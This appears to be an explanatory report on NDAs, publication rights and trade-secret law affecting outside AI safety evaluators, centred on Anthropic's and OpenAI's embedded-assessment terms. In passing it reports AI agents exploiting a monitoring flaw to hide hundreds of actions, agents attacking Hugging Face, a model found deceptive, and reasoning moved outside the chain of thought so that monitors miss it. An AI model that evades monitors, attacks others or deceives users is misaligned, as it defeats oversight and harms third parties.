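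OpenAI could also argue that the finding is a trade secret, because a competitor that knew which training method had produced a deceptive model could avoid that method. This argument is strong for a detailed account of the training but weak for the 4% figure alone, from which a competitor would learn very little. If she wanted to publish without permission after two years, she would therefore be safest publishing only the rate. OpenAI might have been using the model internally throughout those two years, and outsiders would have had no chance to test it.

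### What other developers allow

AI companies other than OpenAI also have rules. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers in its AI safety index. The comparison was based on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

| Developer | When outside evaluators may publish |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | After company review and possible redaction |
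| OpenAI | Without approval if they independently test the released model; after review and possible redaction if they tested it before release |
| Google DeepMind | No right to publish reported; company staff review the data and write the reports |
| xAI | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Without approval once the company has released the model |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No information |

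Z.ai, a Chinese developer, seems to have the most liberal rule, but the evaluator it named belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Such an evaluator may not need the company's approval, but it is unlikely to publish anything the ministry wants to keep quiet. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, so an outsider would not know whom to ask about the findings.

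Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote their own summaries of what evaluators found. OpenAI lets evaluators check its summary for factual errors before release, but makes the final decision about what appears in the system card, the document that describes a model's testing and risks. Readers of the system card therefore see the results OpenAI chose to include, even when the evaluator agrees that every sentence is accurate.

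The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) includes a much stronger option, in which the company promises in advance to reprint an independently written report in full, without redactions. None of the eight developers reported doing this. Such a promise would be hard to make because the company would have to commit to reprinting the report before knowing whether it contained trade secrets. A developer could avoid this risk by giving the evaluator no secrets, but then the report would be less useful.

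These answers come mostly from the companies. They describe the formal rule more clearly than how much text a reviewer typically removes or how long an evaluator waits for approval. "Possible redaction" could mean deleting one model name or half a report.

### What an employee can lose

Employees typically sign a confidentiality agreement much like Greenblatt's and an assignment of inventions, which gives the employer ownership of what they create in their jobs. An outside researcher has more reason to resist an assignment, because her organisation may need to reuse its tests on other developers' models. That would be difficult if each developer owned the tests it had paid for.

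A company can require confidentiality without banning criticism. At the time of Greenblatt's contract, a full-time Anthropic employee said that, as far as they knew, they had not signed a non-disparagement agreement. Before joining, the employee had confirmed that they would be legally free to accuse the company of releasing a model recklessly.

The main difference between employees and outsiders is what the developer can take away. An employee usually depends on the company for her salary and may also hold equity (shares or a right to receive them). If a leak damages the company, her shares lose value. The company may also threaten to withhold equity to keep her quiet, if her contract and the law allow it. In a questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute asks companies whether they have confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. One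 possible answer is that the company has such clauses but has promised in writing never to enforce them against safety disclosures, whether by withholding pay or equity or by suing.

Contractors are in between. Greenblatt received no equity and asked for as little pay as possible. Anthropic could not reduce his fee to a token sum such as one dollar, but it paid him less than it otherwise would have. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. It can still decide whom to hire next time.

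Dismissal is the fastest punishment because an employer can impose it without going to court. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reported that neither the exact information nor the organisation was publicly known, though Bloomberg had linked some of the information to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

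The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. Both accounts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

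OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described, and that the company had not fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express reproduces their statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished a serious leak or used confidentiality as a pretext.

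Freedom to criticise OpenAI did not protect the three researchers from dismissal. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had publicly written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. An employer that tolerates criticism can still dismiss a critic for mishandling information, and the critic may struggle to prove that the real reason was something else.

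The law may not protect her either. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told his followers that California protects whistleblowers from being fired when they report to the government, law enforcement or someone within their company. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to private safety groups. Nolan concluded that the three researchers probably would not qualify for protection.

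OpenAI could not have fired anyone at METR. It could have ended METR's access, or complained and hoped METR would discipline its own staff. An employee can therefore lose their job over a conversation with an evaluator, while the evaluator keeps theirs.

### If a researcher breaks the agreement

Breaking an NDA is a civil wrong, so a court does not send anyone to prison for it. The developer can ask a court for an injunction, which is an order forbidding disclosure or further disclosure, and for damages to compensate it for its losses. It can also withdraw the researcher's access without going to court.

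An injunction is most useful before publication. If a developer learns that an evaluator plans to publish next week, a judge may order her to wait while the court considers the case. In the United States, the developer must generally show that it faces harm that money could not repair, and the judge also considers the public interest. A developer would have a better case against the release of a training method than against a warning about a dangerous product. Anyone who defies an injunction can be fined or even jailed for contempt of court.

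An injunction is much less effective once the information is on the internet. It may stop the evaluator from repeating the secret, but competitors can keep the copies they have made. The lawsuit may also attract more readers than the original leak did.

Courts award damages only after the harm is done, and the developer must prove how much it lost. If an evaluator revealed a release date and a competitor launched a week earlier as a result, the developer would have to estimate how many customers it lost because of that week and how many preferred the other product anyway. If the evaluator revealed that a model deceived its users, and some of them left, the evaluator might argue that the model's behaviour caused the loss. These difficulties make the outcome of a claim uncertain for both sides. A small nonprofit may also be unable to pay a large award, although the expense of defending itself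 could be a serious threat even if it won.

A contract binds only those who agree to it. If an evaluator gives a developer's documents to a journalist who never signed the NDA, the developer can sue the evaluator for breach but normally has no contract claim against the journalist. To sue the journalist, it would need another legal basis, such as trade-secret law.

A developer can withdraw a researcher's access more easily than it can sue her. It cancels her keys and does not invite her back. It doesn't have to prove a loss, and unless the contract promises continued access, it may not even have to prove a breach. Researchers who test public products can also lose access, with less protection. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that enforcing terms of service could lead developers to suspend the accounts of researchers doing safety tests, and that few developers had an adequate appeals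 process.

For an organisation whose main business is testing unreleased models, losing access could be worse than paying damages. The threat of losing access also gives the developer influence over researchers who have done nothing wrong. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as lopsided, with no uniform set of rules to correct it.

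When Greenblatt described his arrangement with Anthropic, a critic objected that contractors who want another contract, and even evaluators who only hope for access one day, might avoid criticising the company. Greenblatt agreed that dependence on access was a problem, but thought that researchers without a job or equity at the company had substantially less of a conflict of interest. The critic expected most of the conflict to remain. One of the two thought that their disagreement was mostly a matter of intuition and probably could not be resolved.

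METR's experience gives some support to Greenblatt's view, since Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-level access months after METR publicly criticized one of the company's risk reports. But METR is well known and hard to replace. A new evaluator with only one client has more to lose from an unwelcome report.

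## Publication rules for evaluators working inside a developer

An embedded evaluator depends on the developer for her desk, laptop and building pass. She also sees more than other outsiders do, so the developer has more reason to control what she publishes. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and a few evaluators negotiated over how much control developers should have.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under NDA. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

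### From promises to contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters, OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence", but wanted developers to remain free to protect sensitive information. That exception is important because a developer that decides what counts as sensitive can remove the evidence for a finding without changing the finding itself.

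Outside groups made their own proposals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommended detailed public reports at least once a quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. The AI Evaluator Forum asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation in an open letter on minimum conditions. By mid-October more than 200 researchers had signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

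The letter also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, would struggle to meet that condition. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for that work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide pointed out.

At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the signatories did not specify how the reviews should work, which left the details to private contracts.

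On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

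Neither reply contradicts the report outright. Anthropic's is consistent with the possibility that the description may have fit some of its discussions, and OpenAI's concerns what it wanted on the day it answered. Reuters' sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check what either company asked for on 5 October. The contracts that followed are better evidence of how the talks ended.

### Observers, and a bar on working at two developers

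One of the two safeguards that Reuters reported as under discussion is having company employees observe embedded teams. This mainly addresses deliberate theft, because an observer makes it harder to photograph a screen or copy a file, but it doesn't affect what evaluators remember after they leave.

How much supervision damages an evaluation depends on what the evaluator is doing. The METR and Redwood Research employees who attacked OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026 had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They still found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, so supervision evidently doesn't ruin a test in which the evaluator attacks software.

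Interviews are different because an employee who thinks a safeguard is failing may not admit it in front of a colleague. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputes his account of the firings, but an employee who believes him will say less with an observer in the room. Keeping company devices on the premises prevents much of the same copying without an observer listening to the interview.

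The other safeguard, which bars evaluators from working at two developers at once, addresses what they remember from their work. Even if it applied only to individuals, it would prevent any one person from seeing how two companies handle the same problem in the same month.

Neither company seems to have applied such a bar to whole organisations, since OpenAI announced assessments by METR in November, a month after METR's staff had moved into Anthropic. A bar on individuals is less burdensome, but a person could still leave one developer on Friday and start at its competitor on Monday. A cooling-off period would prevent this but require more staff. Suppose an evaluation organisation wants six people at each of two developers, and has each person spend six months at one, then wait three months before moving to the other. Each person is embedded for two thirds of the time, so filling the 12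 positions takes 18 people.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

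Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them in public as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News lists customer data, privileged information and architecture among the categories Anthropic may redact, and METR is not supposed to see any of these three. If that list is close to complete, Anthropic has few grounds for cutting anything METR learned with permission.

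The exclusion of privileged information could matter more than it seems, because companies often ask lawyers to lead the inquiry after a serious incident, which can make the inquiry's documents privileged. METR might then have to reconstruct the events from logs and interviews.

METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
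|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge the redactions publicly | None reported |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control therefore holds, more or less, for the upper two tiers but not for the first. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Anthropic has a fair reason to limit them at first, because a newcomer may not know which details are sensitive. But SecureBio has to write its review while the company it is reviewing decides whether to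 promote it. Anthropic could ease this problem by publishing its promotion criteria in advance and basing them on how well an evaluator handles secrets.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic's terms meet the request about redactions and, apart from the architecture, come close to meeting the request for comparable access.

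Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but bank inspectors are there by law and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### OpenAI's November terms

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining how well the company's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It takes no payment. It can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

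Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models, even if it finds that one deceives its users.

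Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions there too. This protects confidential material while still informing people outside management who are supposed to oversee the company. It doesn't help a customer, a regulator or a rival developer with the same problem.

Apollo Research's terms are stricter about conversations. Its six staff may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how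 the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing engineers' mistakes about systems they do not run, and it gives OpenAI advance notice of what its employees have told Apollo.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. An employee outside the approved group therefore can't warn Apollo in confidence. OpenAI may also withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, or for security or intellectual property reasons. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

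METR's assessment will focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire, which studies the calculations inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

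These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI fell short of its pledge, but he was glad that it was letting credible evaluators in without being forced to.

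These terms barely mention background checks. Reuters mentions none in its account of METR's arrangement with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out its protocols under six headings, including one on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but none of the headings refers to background checks. Transluce's terms come closest, since they require OpenAI to approve each embedded staff member and allow it to screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce does not specify whether that screening includes criminal records or personal finances, or whether OpenAI must give a reason for rejecting someone.

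### Explaining a redaction

Before the autumn negotiations, METR had developed a way to review documents that the public could not read in full. For a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft internal review, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. In its published review, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

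Later reviews followed the same method. In March 2026 METR summarized Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, and described the company's redactions. According to METR's updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR saw five passages that the company had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR was free to disagree with Anthropic, and in its original review of the report's section on automated research, METR (2026) concluded that the company's conclusion was not adequately supported.

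A redacted passage might contradict the text around it, and a reviewer who has seen both versions can rule that out without revealing the secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they know that someone outside the companies made it.

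The summer pilot at OpenAI lacked such a statement. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, though they said they expected more transparency in future. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had removed a detail about its computers or the most alarming result.

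Edits are harder for an evaluator to explain to readers than redactions. Anthropic, for example, could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final text. An evaluator can tell readers that something is missing if the developer deletes a paragraph, but there is no gap to point out if it persuades her to replace "serious" with "notable". Publishing the developer's comments with the report would solve this, as long as they contained no secrets.

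### The dispute over architecture

The hardest disagreements concern facts that are both valuable to competitors and relevant to safety, such as a model's architecture (the design of its network). Developers have a good argument for keeping architecture secret. A rival that learns which design worked can skip the experiments that failed, and the advantage may last for several generations of models. Competitors in countries where the developer could never sue can also read a public report. And an evaluator can learn a great deal about how a model behaves without knowing how it is built.

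Evaluators reply that testing a model's behaviour is not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. These arguments support access to the company in general, but they apply to a model's architecture only where the design affects a safeguard.

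Information that a developer wants to keep from rivals sometimes also matters for safety. Many developers monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. Suppose one of them changes the design so that the model does more of its reasoning in internal numbers and writes less of it down. If this made the model cheaper to run, rivals would want to copy it. The change would also weaken every monitor that relies on the written reasoning. An evaluator who didn't know about it might see no sign of misbehavior in the chain of thought and conclude that there was none.

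In a case like this, keeping the architecture out of the evaluator's report does much less harm than preventing her from seeing it. The public needs to know the consequence more than the mechanism, so she could report that the monitor now captures less of the model's reasoning than it used to, and leave out why. But she could report this confidently only if she had seen the design herself.

Anthropic has chosen to withhold source code from outside evaluators, which protects the code from an evaluator who might later advise a competitor. OpenAI restricts publication more. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its assessors may receive source code, training data and technical documentation where an evaluation needs them. But Transluce can't publish what it learns about internal-only models. An evaluator might reasonably want both Anthropic's publication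 rules and the access to source code that OpenAI allows, but neither company has offered that combination.

### The next invitation

METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident is the clearest evidence that fear of losing access affects what evaluators write. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged, Reuters reported, that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

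Evaluators have little reason to invent an admission like this, since it makes their own report look weaker. But readers cannot tell from it how much the text changed. The evaluators may have softened a few adjectives, or left out a criticism they could have defended.

The evaluators worried about their own access, but also that a harsh report might lead another company to handle its next incident alone. More money would not remove that pressure, and METR was already well funded. It reported raising commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

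The investigation shows how valuable another invitation can be. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit, but the work took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had not asked them back, they would have had to write the report from an incomplete record.

A developer can use this power without threatening anyone. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Loss of access is also a poorly targeted sanction, because it would hurt an evaluator who had published an accurate but embarrassing report as much as one who had leaked a training method.

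So far, criticism does not seem to have shut METR out of either OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI signed it up for further work after the Hugging Face report and the flaws in the monitoring system became public. METR has also kept publishing uncomfortable findings about Anthropic. Its 5 November report on how much the company was using AI to speed up model development alarmed some people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation, NPR reported.

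But Anthropic and OpenAI were under heavy political pressure that autumn to show that outsiders were checking them, and dropping METR would have looked bad. A developer under less scrutiny might behave differently. The open letter's demand for protection from retaliation addresses this risk. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed period and let the developer end it early only for a breach of confidentiality or security, with the reason given in writing. The evaluator would still worry about renewal, but not about losing access halfway through a critical report.

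## Trade-secret law: what it punishes and what it exempts

Trade-secret law can reach people who never signed an NDA, such as a rival or a journalist who got the information from someone who did. The main US civil statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016, which lets owners of trade secrets sue in federal court. Congress added it to the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes some trade-secret theft a crime, so the civil claim and the crimes share one definition of a trade secret.

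### What a developer has to prove

The definition of a trade secret in the U.S. Code (2021) covers information in any form, written down or not. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

Suppose an evaluator learns that a developer cut its training costs by a third by changing the order in which the model sees its data. A rival would pay for this information and could not get it by querying the model, so it easily passes the economic test. Knowing only that one order failed might also pass, because a rival could then skip that experiment. A flaw that anyone can find by querying the public model would not pass.

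Hiding an embarrassing fact, such as an accident, doesn't make it a trade secret, because a trade secret's value has to come from what competitors could do with the information. But a report on the accident may also describe the company's computer systems, and that description could qualify.

Many courts require a developer to identify its trade secret precisely enough for the defendant to respond, so it can't simply claim that everything about its model is secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by a Boston law firm, notes that plaintiffs in AI cases tend to claim too much. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, its original complaint referred to code and infrastructure in general terms. The amended version listed the source code of its Grok model, its methods for cabling and cooling data centres, and its suppliers' prices, among other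 things.

The developer must then show misappropriation, which is the wrongful acquisition, disclosure or use of a trade secret. Acquisition is wrongful if it involves improper means such as theft, bribery or electronic spying. Federal prosecutors alleged something like this in October 2026, when they accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*).

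Reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made, is not improper under the DTSA. An academic who infers a model's size from its public answers has therefore probably not misappropriated a trade secret, although the developer's terms of service may still forbid it.

An evaluator usually acquires a trade secret with permission, so the developer has to show that she disclosed or used it without consent when she knew, or had reason to know, that she had a duty to keep it secret. Her NDA makes that duty easy to prove. A person who never signed anything can also be liable if she knew, or should have known, that her source was breaking such a duty. A company that hires an evaluator and receives from her a file with a competitor's name on every page would struggle to deny that it knew or should have known. A journalist might be in a similar position, but constitutional protection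 for the press would make an American court reluctant to stop her from publishing.

A developer that wins can get an injunction, damages for its loss, and any additional profit the defendant made. The court can instead replace these damages with a reasonable royalty, roughly what the defendant would have paid for a licence. This helps a developer that can't show how many customers it lost to a leak. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice the damages on top of the original amount and make the defendant pay the developer's legal fees. For example, if the developer lost $1 million and the defendant gained another $500,000, the damages would be $1.5 million and the total could reach $4.5 million before fees.

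The court can also order a developer that sued in bad faith to pay the defendant's legal fees. OpenAI asked for this in its answer to xAI's suit. Such awards are rare, according to Beck Reed Riden, and most courts grant them only if the claim had no reasonable basis and the motive for bringing it was improper. A small evaluator that defeated a weak claim would therefore usually have to pay for its own defence.

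### Why trusted people still have to sign

Suppose a developer's chief scientist describes an unpublished training method to a professor without any agreement, and the professor tells nobody. A year later, an engineer steals documents describing the method. The engineer's lawyer could argue that the company had not taken reasonable measures to protect the method, because it had already disclosed it without conditions.

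The argument might fail, because courts don't require perfect security and can sometimes infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances. But having the professor sign an NDA would have removed the argument with little effort. A developer may therefore ask a trusted researcher for an NDA mainly to strengthen future cases against other people.

Developers also need to show that they enforce secrecy. To show it had taken reasonable measures, xAI pointed to its employees' confidentiality agreements, limits on who could see Grok's code, multifactor authentication and monitoring for unusual downloads. It also required departing employees to certify that they had returned or deleted all confidential material. An evaluator that restricts files to one project team, as METR does, helps the developer show that it took reasonable measures to protect the information it shared.

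Developers want an NDA to meet the reasonable-measures test, but the test doesn't justify every clause in one. To protect a training method, a developer has to control who learns it, but doesn't have to approve every sentence an evaluator writes about the model's behaviour. Nothing in the definition of a trade secret suggests that narrow redactions, like those in Anthropic's agreement with METR, would protect the method any less.

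### The two federal crimes

*Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) distinguishes two offences under the Economic Espionage Act by who is meant to benefit. The maximum penalties below are for an individual and come from Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
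|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner, who must gain economically | A foreign government, or its agent or instrument |
| Injury to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will happen | No requirement |
| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No requirement |
| Maximum for each count | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |

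For both offences, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted knowingly. They can also charge an attempt, so a researcher who tries to sell a file may have committed a crime even if the buyer never receives it.

A careless slip normally meets neither definition. An evaluator who mentions a release date in a lift or leaves her laptop on a train does not mean to enrich anyone, and she may not even realise that she has revealed a secret. She may have broken her NDA, and the developer might try a civil claim, which does not require an intent to cause harm, but prosecutors would have little basis for charges.

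A deliberate public warning is a closer case. Suppose a researcher publishes a training method because she believes it makes models dangerous. She acts knowingly and probably expects publication to harm the developer. But theft of trade secrets also requires an intent to benefit somebody else economically, and her aim is to warn people. Prosecutors could reply that she knew competitors would copy the method, but expecting a result is not the same as intending it. She would therefore have a better defence against the criminal charge than against a civil claim.

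### Linwei Ding's conviction and sentence

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account, and in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded them to his own computer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The original indictment cited more than 500 files, and a later one cited more than 1,000.

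While still at Google, Ding received an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and later founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that they also alleged an intern used Ding's Google badge while Ding was in China, to make it seem that he was at the office.

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and held that hoping to profit from a company in China was not enough. Ding did not apply to a government-backed talent programme until later in 2023. The judge also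 described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The seven theft convictions still carried a combined maximum of 70 years. *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reports that prosecutors asked for nearly six years and Ding asked for home confinement. Chhabria considered the standard sentencing range of zero to six months too lenient, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release.

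Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put the fine at $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

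The gap between 70 years and one year makes the statutory maximum a poor guide to the sentence a thief can expect. However, taking the files with the necessary intent was enough for a conviction, and prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had built a computer with Google's designs.

### xAI against Xuechen Li, and then against OpenAI

xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025, after he had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged that he had uploaded its entire code base to a personal account. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) combined a trade-secret claim with claims for breach of his confidentiality agreement, violation of California's computer-access law, and fraud. A plaintiff that combines claims in this way may still win on the contract if the court decides that some of the information was not a trade secret.

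Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a temporary restraining order five days later. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and accounts for a forensic examination. He also had to list everywhere he had stored xAI's confidential information. Until xAI confirmed that all of it was gone, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff.

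Li was also under criminal investigation. According to his filings, the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. If he told xAI where he had stored its code, prosecutors might use the answer against him, but if he refused, xAI could ask the civil court to infer that the answer would have hurt his case. On 9 September Lin ordered him to testify but let him invoke his right against self-incrimination question by question. She scheduled a hearing on a longer-lasting injunction for 2 December 2025. An evaluator who was sued and criminally investigated at the same time would face the same dilemma.

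xAI did much worse against OpenAI, which it sued in September 2025. Lin dismissed that case in February 2026, let xAI amend its complaint, and dismissed it for good on 15 June. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that he disclosed secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, Lin reasoned, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

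xAI's early success against Li had also weakened its case against OpenAI. After the restraining order, OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Since he never started work there, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used anything he took.

Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have had to show that stolen code influenced a model that even its builders can't fully explain. Beck Reed Riden compares this with a 2019 case between two self-driving car companies, WeRide and AllRide. WeRide accused its former chief executive and its head of hardware of taking source code to AllRide. Ten weeks after the hardware chief left, AllRide demonstrated abilities that an expert testified it could not have developed in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where the stolen code would work. The court granted an injunction.

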